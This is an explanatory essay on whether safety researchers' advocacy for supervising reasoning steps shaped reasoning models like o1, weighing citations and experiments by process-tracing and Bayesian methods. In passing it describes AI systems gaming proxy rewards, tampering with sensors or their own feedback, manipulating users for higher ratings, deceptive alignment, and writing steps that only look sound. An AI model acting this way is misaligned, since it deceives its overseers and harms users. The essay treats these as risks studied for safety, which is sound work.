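# Did safety researchers influence the teams that built reasoning models? How to weigh the evidence

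## Background: reasoning models and the case for supervising steps

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI announced o1, the model that made the approach famous, in September 2024. The Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 followed in 2025, and all major general-purpose models are now trained this way, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

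In the years before o1, some AI safety researchers argued that AI should reason in steps that people can read and check. A few of them also argued that training should reward the steps. Reasoning models write steps that people can often read. It is hard to tell from outside whether the safety researchers influenced this, because AI companies publish little about the reasons for their decisions. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, and an answer for OpenAI may not hold for Google DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

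### Chains of thought, rewards and a wrong step

Researchers call the intermediate steps a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example in which two systems get a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. The system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer badly. The reasoning system works through the clues, compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power every time, but they can greatly improve results on hard problems. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with one attempt per problem, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and o1 solved 74%.

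In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can be based on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first version of ChatGPT, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Scoring is easier in mathematics and code, because a program can compare the answer with a key or run the code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

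An automatic check of the answer can miss a good deal. Suppose the task is to simplify the fraction 16/64, and a model writes this:

1. The digit 6 appears both above and below the line.
2. Cancel the sixes.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, since 64 is four times 16, but step 2 is invalid because digits can't be cancelled as if they were factors. The same step would turn 13/34 into 1/4, when its true value is about 0.38.

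Under outcome supervision, the feedback depends only on the final result. The checker finds 1/4 in the answer key and gives the solution full marks, so training makes the model more likely to cancel digits again. Under process supervision, also called step supervision, each step gets its own feedback, and step 2 loses marks regardless of the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution like this one a trace error, meaning a correct final answer with at least one incorrect step. That study measured trace errors on grade-school exercises, but the problem has persisted beyond them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that even leading models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic.

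Developers train an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, and a process reward model to predict whether each step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores to get one score for the whole solution. If a process reward model gave the three steps above probabilities of 0.99, 0.02 and 0.95 of being correct, the solution would score about 0.02. An outcome reward model could give the same solution a score close to 1.

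Process supervision is expensive. Applying an answer key a million times costs almost nothing, but step labels have to come from people who understand the problem or from a reward model trained on their labels. Unlike an answer key, though, step labels show where a solution went wrong.

The difference between readable steps and supervised steps matters for any claim of influence. A developer can train a model to write a chain of thought but reward only the final answer. The steps may then be readable, but nobody has supervised them. Safety researchers asked for readable steps and, in some cases, for supervision of those steps as well, and a company could follow one request and ignore the other.

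### Ought's argument for process

Ought was an applied machine learning lab that built a research assistant called Elicit. In April 2022 it published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, which is probably the most explicit case for supervising steps. They said it contained almost no new ideas, and credited those that were new mainly to the safety researcher Paul Christiano and to Jon Uesato of DeepMind.

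Stuhlmüller and Byun place machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems made of subtasks that people understand, whose reasoning steps are supervised. At the other end are systems that an algorithm tunes as a whole ("end to end") for good final results. Most systems fall somewhere between. For example, developers could train an AI business adviser on business returns, so that it learns whatever choices look good in hindsight, or they could train it to imitate choices that a well-equipped supervisor approves before anyone knows how they turn out.

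People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Ought's everyday example was the literature review. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help has to narrow the question, search for studies, discard those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and combine what remains. They can't check the conclusion against a known answer, so their only reason to believe it is that each step was sound.

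The essay's short-term argument is about usefulness. Outcome data are plentiful for tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in short conversations. They are hard or impossible to get for forecasts over decades, government policy, and research on AI safety itself. If developers know only how to train on outcomes, AI will get good at the quick tasks first. Ought thought this was the wrong order, because society would need help with the slow tasks to handle AI well. To train on a slow task without outcomes, developers have to break it into short tasks that each make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition.

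The long-term argument is about catastrophe, and Ought calls the conclusion "safety by construction". Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on a proxy, some measure of whether things seem good. As systems become more capable, more effort goes into raising that measure. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution raises it more easily than doing the job, a system will eventually do that. If every component is instead included because someone had a good argument that it would fill a role they understood, there is no final measure to game, and Stuhlmüller and Byun concluded that people may be able to avoid this kind of failure. They added that smaller, more readable components leave a model less room to hold extensive knowledge that its developers cannot see.

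The argument depends heavily on whoever judges the steps. A judgment that a step looks good is also a proxy, and a system under enough training pressure could learn to write steps that merely look good. Supervising steps makes this harder but does not prevent it, since a single step is easier to examine than a long plan.

Stuhlmüller and Byun then considered which approach would win. They described both as attractors, meaning that once a field has settled on one, it is hard to switch. The pull toward outcomes exists because developers can nearly always improve a system on a given metric by training it end to end, whatever its original design. After that training, the system's components no longer mean what they used to.

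To explain the pull toward process, Ought imagined an advanced system in which one component proposes actions and gives reasons for them, while an evaluator looks for errors. The proposer suggests changing some weights simply because the overall score would rise. The evaluator rejects the change because it would leave a component without a role that makes sense on its own, so the system stays process-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this attractor looks much narrower than the one toward outcomes. It works only within individual systems, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that do not.

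They also acknowledged that process-based systems were ahead in 2022 only because most software used little machine learning. Within machine learning, they wrote, the history was "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", since computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems that end-to-end training replaced. They observed that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their research taste also favored outcomes. They thought impressive results from process supervision might change that taste. This is the closest the essay comes to a theory of how advocates could move a company like OpenAI, and it relies more on published results than on persuasion. In their view, even partial success would be enough, because if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want to switch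 to process supervision and could do so only if somebody had already worked out how.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, did not believe in the second attractor. He agreed that a component that vetoes end-to-end changes would keep a system process-based, but he saw no reason for the system's maintainers to install one, since in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimise for the result. Vendrov thought that modular systems could still win on cost. A maker of robotic arms could train one network to turn camera images into motor commands, but it would likely be much cheaper to join a general vision network to a general action network, because many other users share the expense of training those. Another reader replied that maintainers have a selfish reason to care about process, since a system trained only on outcomes may misbehave when conditions differ from those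 in training.

The objection to the attractor is a good one, and Ought had already conceded half of it, but it weakens the forecast more than the recommendation. If nothing pulls companies toward process supervision, the case for pushing them toward it is, if anything, more urgent. Vendrov separately doubted the recommendation because complicated process-based systems may not be easier to make safe. Vendrov could probably predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of handwritten lines. On that view, human supervisors might make better use of their limited time by specifying the outcome.

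### Christiano on agents that work in readable steps

The idea spread among people concerned with AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, took it up in August 2022. He cited Ought and named Christiano as the main source, as Steven Byrnes recounts in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023).

Christiano led a team on language-model alignment at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. In 2023 he published his own case, which concerned language-model agents. These agents, of which AutoGPT was the well-known example at the time, pursue a goal by calling a language model repeatedly. Each call handles a subtask that a person can understand and passes on its results in a form that a person can read. Christiano argued that evaluators should share what they learn about the abilities of such agents, even if this helped others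 build better ones, partly because he considered the agents an unusually safe route to powerful AI.

Christiano gave several reasons for supervising steps. The agent takes steps that a person would rate highly in light of the goal, so the model's estimate of what people would accept informs every step, and nobody has to reduce the goal to a number that a system could game. Dividing the work well also lets a weaker model reach a given level of performance, and he expected weaker models to carry less risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it has other aims. Finally, breaking a task into understandable pieces gives people more places to see what is going on and intervene.

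Christiano said this was not a reason to build such agents as fast as possible. He tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents would do more good than harm, but he would hesitate to speed it up for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged others from trying. He thought companies would pursue the improvements anyway, so a safety researcher who joined in would add little. He also thought faster progress would draw more investment into AI and leave less time to prepare.

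Christiano weighed that harm against an argument about "overhang". If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, easy improvements to agents pile up, and someone will later make them all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, when the easy improvements had run out. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much by then, so the half day gained would roughly make up for the day lost. For the first guess, he was open to anything from zero to 0.9 of a day, so the net effect could be good or bad.

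A commenter agreed that readable agents would be good but said the field would not build them. The commenter expected that the fastest path to capable agents would be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would produce systems that are hard to audit. Existing training already pushed models to plan internally, because it favoured short answers. The commenter also predicted that, as models improved, their chains of thought would become less faithful to the computation that produces the answer.

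Christiano offered to bet on it. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make only a marginal difference to performance, and that models trained that way would still use steps that people could follow, at least on the surface. The commenter was closer to the truth about how much the training would help, since OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning. But o1 works through a long chain of thought in ordinary language, so Christiano was closer on the form the reasoning would take.

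Like Ought, Christiano was unsure whether the safer method could compete. In the discussion under his post, he favoured what he called process-based reinforcement learning, which rewards an action based on an overseer's evaluation of it and never on what happens when the system carries it out. He saw a good chance that even this would fall short, and that developers would then need new techniques or have to use outcomes carefully.

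### What depends on the answer

Ought published its essay in April 2022. Researchers at DeepMind tested step supervision on mathematics problems that November, researchers at OpenAI did the same in May 2023, and OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. If the advocacy helped to bring o1 about sooner, then safety research hastened one of the largest recent jumps in AI capability. Stuhlmüller and Byun did not discuss that downside, although Christiano did weigh the downside of speeding up agents. If the advocacy made reasoning models more legible than they would otherwise have been, it benefited safety, since OpenAI itself counts being able to observe a model's thinking "in a legible way" among the safety advantages of chain of thought. Both could be true, and safety researchers who are deciding today whether to work on methods that also make AI more capable would want to know whether each effect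 occurred and roughly how large it was.

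## Stating the claim and deciding what would count as evidence

"Safety researchers influenced reasoning models" could mean at least four things: they supplied the idea, they supplied a method, they moved money, computing power and staff towards the work, or they changed the models' design. Any of these could be true without the others, so a citation that supports the claim about method may not be evidence about who approved the budget.

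### Four claims

If safety researchers supplied the idea, the people who started the reasoning projects read the case for step-by-step reasoning in safety writing, or heard it from safety colleagues, before they had their own plans. Their early plans would probably repeat something distinctive from that case, such as Ought's point about tasks whose outcomes nobody can check. If the claim is false, they got the idea elsewhere, perhaps from colleagues who had noticed that models solve more problems when they write out their work, and would have had it even if nobody had worried about AI safety. Anyone who makes this claim also has to say whether they mean readable steps or supervised ones.

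A method is something more concrete, such as a set of labelled solutions, a reward model, a training recipe or the code to run it. If safety researchers supplied one, the team behind a model such as o1 trained the model with that method or one recognisably derived from it. If they did not, the team rewarded only final answers or built its own tools. The team's motives don't matter here, since engineers can use a tool without sharing the worries of the person who made it.

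The claim about resources is harder to state precisely. If it is true, an executive approved a budget or transferred staff while safety researchers were asking for this, and their arguments or results were part of the reason. If it is false, executives based budgets on test scores and expected sales, and safety came up only later, in publicity. Ought hoped for a case in between, in which a safety researcher's experiment persuades an executive because it raised scores in mathematics. The researcher would then have influenced the funding, but not through the safety argument.

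Safety researchers could also have changed the design without helping to start the work. For example, a company might keep the chain of thought in ordinary language when a less readable format would be more efficient, or refuse to train on the steps so that they stay informative. The best evidence would be a choice that put the company at a disadvantage, with a safety reason recorded at the time. If the claim is false, the steps are readable only because developers start from models trained on human text, and the models would look the same if the safety staff had never commented.

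If any of these claims is true, the steps between the cause and the effect should have left traces. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, gives the extinction of the dinosaurs as an example. If an asteroid killed them by setting off forest fires that darkened the sky, 65-million-year-old sediment all over the world should contain soot. Similarly, if a safety researcher's essay led to a funded project at OpenAI, we would expect to find a link such as a memo, a meeting or a pilot experiment at about the right time.

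### Contributing, causing and hastening

A person contributes to an outcome by doing part of the work behind it. Their influence is counterfactual if the outcome would have been different, or come later, without them. Someone who labelled a thousand solutions for a reasoning model contributed to it, but their counterfactual influence was close to zero if the company could have hired a replacement the next day.

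Safety researchers have already argued over this distinction about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people in the safety community thought it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. His contribution was not in doubt. He replied that the method had little effect on profits at first, and that as its effect grew, it became more certain that somebody would have developed the method anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work on the method and on early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

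A commenter thought the effect was far larger. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter credited most of its success to human feedback. The commenter considered ChatGPT equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano objected that someone would soon have closed the gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. Their views turned out to be closer when they estimated the effect in time. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

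The same question applies to reasoning models. If safety researchers brought them about, nobody would have built them without the advocacy, which is very hard to believe of a technique that improves results so much. If safety researchers brought them forward, o1 would have appeared later without the advocacy, for example in the spring of 2025 instead of September 2024. Even a delay of that size could matter. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the argument that advancing capabilities matters little when others would soon do the same work, and concludes that the downsides are much higher than they appear. Dates matter less for the claim about design, which compares the model OpenAI released with the one it would have released without the advice.

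Counterfactual effects do not have to add up to 100%. Another commenter on Christiano's post imagined two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. If each gets credit for everything that would not have happened without them, the total is twice the company's impact. So showing that somebody else was essential to o1, such as a reinforcement learning specialist with no interest in safety, does not refute a claim about safety researchers.

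### Four tests from process tracing

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single event from documents and interviews. One method, which political scientists call process tracing, is to work out what each explanation predicts about the details of the case and then check those details. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) grades predictions on two scales. A prediction is certain to the extent that it has to come true if the explanation is right, and unique to the extent that no other explanation predicts the same thing. Combining high or low certainty with high or low uniqueness gives four tests, illustrated below with invented examples.

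A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is neither certain nor unique. Suppose an engineer on the o1 team used social media in 2022 to recommend Ought's essay. That recommendation is slightly more likely if the team took the idea from safety researchers, but people recommend many essays they never act on, and an engineer who did take the idea from Ought might never have posted about it.

In a *hoop test*, the prediction must hold if the claim is true, but it could also hold if the claim is false. For example, if Ought's April 2022 essay gave OpenAI the idea, OpenAI cannot have had a detailed plan for the same project in 2021. Finding such a plan would disprove the claim. If the earliest plan dates from 2023, the claim remains possible, but so does every other explanation that involves something from before 2023.

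A *smoking gun* is unique but not certain. It might be a manager's request for chips to train on labelled steps, written before the project had any results, that gives the alignment team's argument as the reason. Such a document would be hard to explain if safety researchers had not helped to move resources. Not finding one would prove little, because the manager could have made the same case in conversation.

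A *doubly decisive* test is both certain and unique. The complete training code for o1, with its history, would come close to being such a test of the claim about method. The claim would be true if the code used scores from a reward model that safety researchers had built, and false if it used nothing of theirs.

Van Evera says that most of the predictions scholars work with are, unfortunately, straws in the wind. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) adds that how a piece of evidence is classified depends on what the investigator already knows. Its example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone finds a racehorse's trainer dead with a surgical knife. An extraordinary knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse, but one that is only somewhat unusual may be a coincidence, which makes it a straw in the wind. The safety paragraph in the invented request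 for chips could lose its force in the same way. If managers at the company added such a paragraph to every request, it would show very little about why anyone approved this one.

An investigator can sometimes combine weak tests into a decisive one. Holmes has three suspects in the trainer's death. Two fail hoop tests, and several straws in the wind then point to the third, the horse, which had kicked him. This works because the list of suspects is complete and only one of them struck the blow. The method would be much less useful for explaining o1, since several explanations could be true together. Proof that OpenAI wanted higher scores in mathematics would not rule out a role for safety researchers. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science.

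### Likelihood ratios

The four tests sort evidence into kinds. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, consider the sorting unnecessary, because evidence always favours one explanation over another by some amount, and an investigator can estimate the amount directly. They recommend imagining a world in which an explanation is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be there, then doing the same for its rival. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in the first world divided by its probability in the second. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

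$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two explanations and $E$ is the evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, however striking it looks.

The claim has to be compared with a specific rival explanation, because "the claim is false" is too vague. In one of Fairfield and Charman's examples, the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove counts heavily against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. Likewise, a citation of a safety paper in a paper on reasoning models is good evidence against the explanation that the team had never come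 across safety research, but poor evidence against the explanation that the team was pursuing performance, knew the safety work, and cited it out of courtesy.

The simple form of the rule compares explanations that cannot both be true, so explanations that overlap need some reworking first. Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing them by degree. For example, the idea could have come mainly from safety researchers, mainly from people working on performance, or about equally from both. The boundaries between these options are fuzzy, which Fairfield and Charman concede is a difficulty with the method.

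They also advise treating the fact that a person made a statement as the evidence, because whether the statement is true depends on which explanation is right. If a presidential adviser says that a public appeal persuaded Congress to pass a pension reform, the investigator should ask how likely the adviser would be to say so if the president's chief of staff had bribed Congress. The investigator should ask the same kind of question when a company employee credits safety research for a successful product.

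Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, the unit for loudness, to give a feel for the numbers. The value is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels for evidence that strongly settles a choice between two explanations. Another scholar's example of a smoking gun gave the evidence a probability of 0.2 under one explanation and 0.05 under the other. That ratio of 4 is only about 6 decibels, which they thought too weak to call a smoking gun.

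### Counting the same people three times

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that safety researchers supplied a method used in o1. They then learn that a paper by the o1 team cites a safety paper, that the two papers share an author, and that this author had moved from a safety team to the reasoning team. Suppose also that each finding, taken alone, is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

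If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, which raises the claim's probability from 20% to 67%.

But suppose all three findings exist because one researcher changed teams. Say the move had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, which gives the ratio of 2. After the move, the new team will almost certainly list this researcher as an author on its papers, whether or not anyone used the safety team's method. Researchers also tend to cite their own earlier work. Say that, given the move, the chance of a shared author is 95% and the chance of a citation is 90%, whether or not the claim is true. Then the shared author and the citation each have a ratio of 1 and don't change the odds. The move alone raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

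Multiplying the ratios is still correct, as long as each one takes account of the evidence already counted. The second ratio should measure how much more likely the second finding is under the claim *given the first*. Fairfield and Charman stress this point and apply it in a study of a 2005 Chilean tax reform. A finance ministry official and the former president both told the investigator that the right-wing opposition had given way because its candidate had complained publicly about inequality. Fairfield and Charman counted the two statements as one piece of evidence, since the president and the ministry would have discussed it and reached a shared view.

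Findings can depend on each other even when neither caused the other. An informant's statement in December cannot have caused a newspaper article from the previous May, but the informant may have read the article. For reasoning models, the common source is often a small group of people. AI research teams move between projects and companies together, keep their citation habits, and thank former colleagues. One friendship between a safety researcher and an engineer could produce an acknowledgement, a joint paper and later a job offer.

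If many companies had developed training from human feedback on their own, this would have supported Christiano's view that the method was coming anyway. The commenter who argued with him in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* knew of one company besides OpenAI that had done so, Anthropic, but set it aside because it was "in substantial parts the same employees" as OpenAI. A team with no connection to Christiano would have been better evidence.

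Real cases will usually fall between full independence and complete overlap. If the o1 team credited the researcher who moved with leading the design of its reward model, that would add some evidence beyond the move itself, because many people who change teams go on to do unrelated work. The table adds a middle case with ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2, and shows the result for other starting points.

| Probability at the start | Findings overlap completely | Findings overlap partly | Findings are independent |
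|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 29% | 47% |
| 20% | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 78% | 89% |

Someone who starts at 50% and counts the evidence once can reach the same probability as someone who starts at 20% and counts it three times, so two people can agree on the conclusion while disagreeing about nearly all the reasoning behind it. Fairfield and Charman think the method is most valuable for finding out where people disagree. They also suggest trying several starting probabilities, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting probability.

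They acknowledge that numbers can give vague judgments false precision and that, when the evidence points in different directions, small changes to the estimates can reverse the result. Their analysis of the Chilean case alone was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. Other scholars have since questioned whether the benefits justify the effort, and Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) defended the approach in *Understanding Bayesianism*. For the origins of reasoning models, a full calculation would be hard to take seriously because most estimates would be guesses. The habits behind the approach are still useful, especially checking whether a new piece of evidence is really new.

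### The records that would settle it

The best evidence would be internal company records from before anyone knew the work would succeed. Planning documents from when OpenAI decided to pursue reasoning models would show where its researchers thought the idea came from, especially if the drafts included rejected alternatives. Requests for computing power would show who asked, why, and what they received. Comparing the reasoning team's plans before and after dated messages with safety staff could show whether advice changed the design. The training code would be better evidence than any of these for the claim about method.

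Some of OpenAI's internal records are now public because of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, filed in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. According to Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*, they included parts of the 2025 depositions of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and two former leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. More exhibits came out during the trial, and The Verge (2026) listed them as they appeared, starting with those released on April 29. One is an email exchange between Altman and Musk from June 2015, before OpenAI existed. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

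The lawyers chose these documents to argue about the company's mission, so any account of how o1 began would be incidental. The depositions of Sutskever and Murati are still worth searching, because they were OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer for most of the time it was developing its reasoning models. Records from this case could contain little about decisions at DeepSeek or Google DeepMind.

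A missing record counts against a claim only to the extent that the claim predicts the record would exist and be available. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Their diaries, letters and official archives do not mention a conspiracy. Some historians conclude that there was none, and others answer that good conspirators leave no records. OpenAI would keep its planning documents private whoever had inspired them, so the lack of a public plan that credits safety researchers is almost no evidence against their influence. If a complete set of messages from the planning period came out and nobody in it mentioned the researchers' arguments, that would count heavily against the claims about the idea and about resources.

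Without such records, an outsider must rely on what companies and researchers publish for other purposes: papers with their citations and author lists, career histories, interviews, the models themselves and the dates of all these. Most of this evidence will only slightly strengthen or weaken the claim, and much of it will trace back to the same few people.

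## Following citations and acknowledgements

Reference lists are the easiest of these records to search, and they contain one chain of citations from safety writing to OpenAI. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind cited the essay by Ought in their 2022 study of step supervision. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI cited both the essay and the DeepMind study, along with an essay by the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. If published safety arguments reached OpenAI's work on reasoning, they probably did so through these papers.

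### Ought and DeepMind

Ideas passed between Ought and DeepMind in both directions, although the dates alone suggest that Ought had the idea and DeepMind tested it. Stuhlmüller and Byun thank Jonathan Uesato, one of the DeepMind study's three lead authors, for discussions and for feedback on a draft. So the DeepMind study cites a text that Uesato had helped to improve.

DeepMind also had a version of the idea before the essay was written. In 2020, Uesato, Ramana Kumar and several colleagues published two papers on tampering, in which an AI system corrupts its own feedback to get a better score. For example, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it,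 so training does not encourage the manipulation. Uesato and colleagues describe the 2020 algorithms as a particularly pure version of process-based feedback. The claim that Ought gave DeepMind the idea therefore fails a hoop test. Safety researchers may still have supplied it, but some of them already worked at DeepMind.

Uesato and colleagues cite the essay for the worry that training on results alone may produce models whose strategies people find hard to understand. They also cite it for the distinction between process and outcomes, which they had seen in blog posts and informal discussion. To their knowledge, theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction.

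That claim is more about the terms than the practice. Since the mid-2010s, researchers had trained some neural networks only on the final answers to tasks such as sorting lists, and trained others to imitate every step. OpenAI's WebGPT, a 2021 model that answers questions by browsing the web, had learned both from people's browsing steps and from the quality of its final answers.

In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a reward model on step labels, in a paper about making language models better reasoners. A program produced the labels by comparing the intermediate results in different solutions. When Uesato and colleagues tried a version of this, their system got 15.9% of answers wrong, compared with 14.1% with human step labels. Li's paper still suggests that researchers who only wanted higher scores would have started scoring steps without influence from safety researchers.

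### The DeepMind experiment

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI researchers had released in 2021. They compared methods that ranged from supervising mostly the solution process to supervising mostly the outcome. In the most process-based method, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. In the most outcome-based method, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on those, and repeated the cycle up to five times.

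In the test, each system wrote 96 solutions to each of 1,319 new problems, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one solution for each problem. Human raters read 200 solutions with correct answers from each of the main systems and looked for bad steps.

| Training | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Bad steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
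| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
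| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar final answers, though outcome supervision needed only a few characters of human input per problem and imitation needed a full written solution. They differed in the steps leading to those answers. For example, one model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

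The abstract reports that reasoning errors fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% is for PaLM, a much larger Google model that had a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training on these problems. The 3.4% is for a system that imitated human solutions and then trained against an outcome reward model, so the drop doesn't measure the difference between outcome and process supervision. A fairer comparison is between the systems that used a reward model only to choose a solution. After training on outcomes, 12.4% of their right answers had bad steps, compared with about 4% after training on human solutions.

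The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at catching bad steps. Its scores agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step rarely leads to the right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

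The method in the last row of the table is the closest to what safety researchers had asked for. At each step the model proposed 96 continuations, a process reward model picked the best, and the model then trained on the resulting solutions. This did about as well as reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model. The figures for bad steps are rough, though, since the 3.4% would be zero if both raters had to find an error and 6.8% if one was enough.

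### The OpenAI experiment

Lightman and colleagues followed a similar method but started from a stronger model, GPT-4, and used harder problems, from a set of competition problems called MATH. People marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had collected for training.

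The team mostly showed labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had the wrong final answer, since the reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a later test on smaller models, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

To test the reward models, the researchers had one fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. With the process reward model, the system solved 78.2% of a representative sample of MATH problems, more than with an outcome reward model or a majority vote. The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

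Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are flawed, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions and the outcome model had about ten times as many. More human labels would have cost too much, so they used their best process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. Process supervision did better again. It also did better when the labelling model judged whole solutions, which meant the outcome reward model was no longer trained to approve solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

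The study never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out. Their results show that step labels help a reward model choose among finished solutions, but not that they help train a model to reason, which someone would need to know before building a reasoning model around such labels.

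Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance that a developer loses by choosing a safer method. In their discussion section, Lightman and colleagues made the claim that matters most for advocacy. They wrote that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is safer and also performs better, and that this could lead more developers to adopt it. The term doesn't include the cost of the 800,000 labels, and they said they did not know how far the result would hold outside mathematics.

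### The reasons each team gave

Neither team mentions safety in its abstract. Uesato and colleagues give education as their example of a field where bad reasoning matters, since a student needs correct steps as well as a correct answer. They first raise safety in the second paragraph of the introduction, where they write that understandable steps may one day help people notice when a system uses deception to get good-looking results. Later they discuss tampering for several paragraphs and cite Cotra's essay for the possibility that a system takes complete control of its own feedback.

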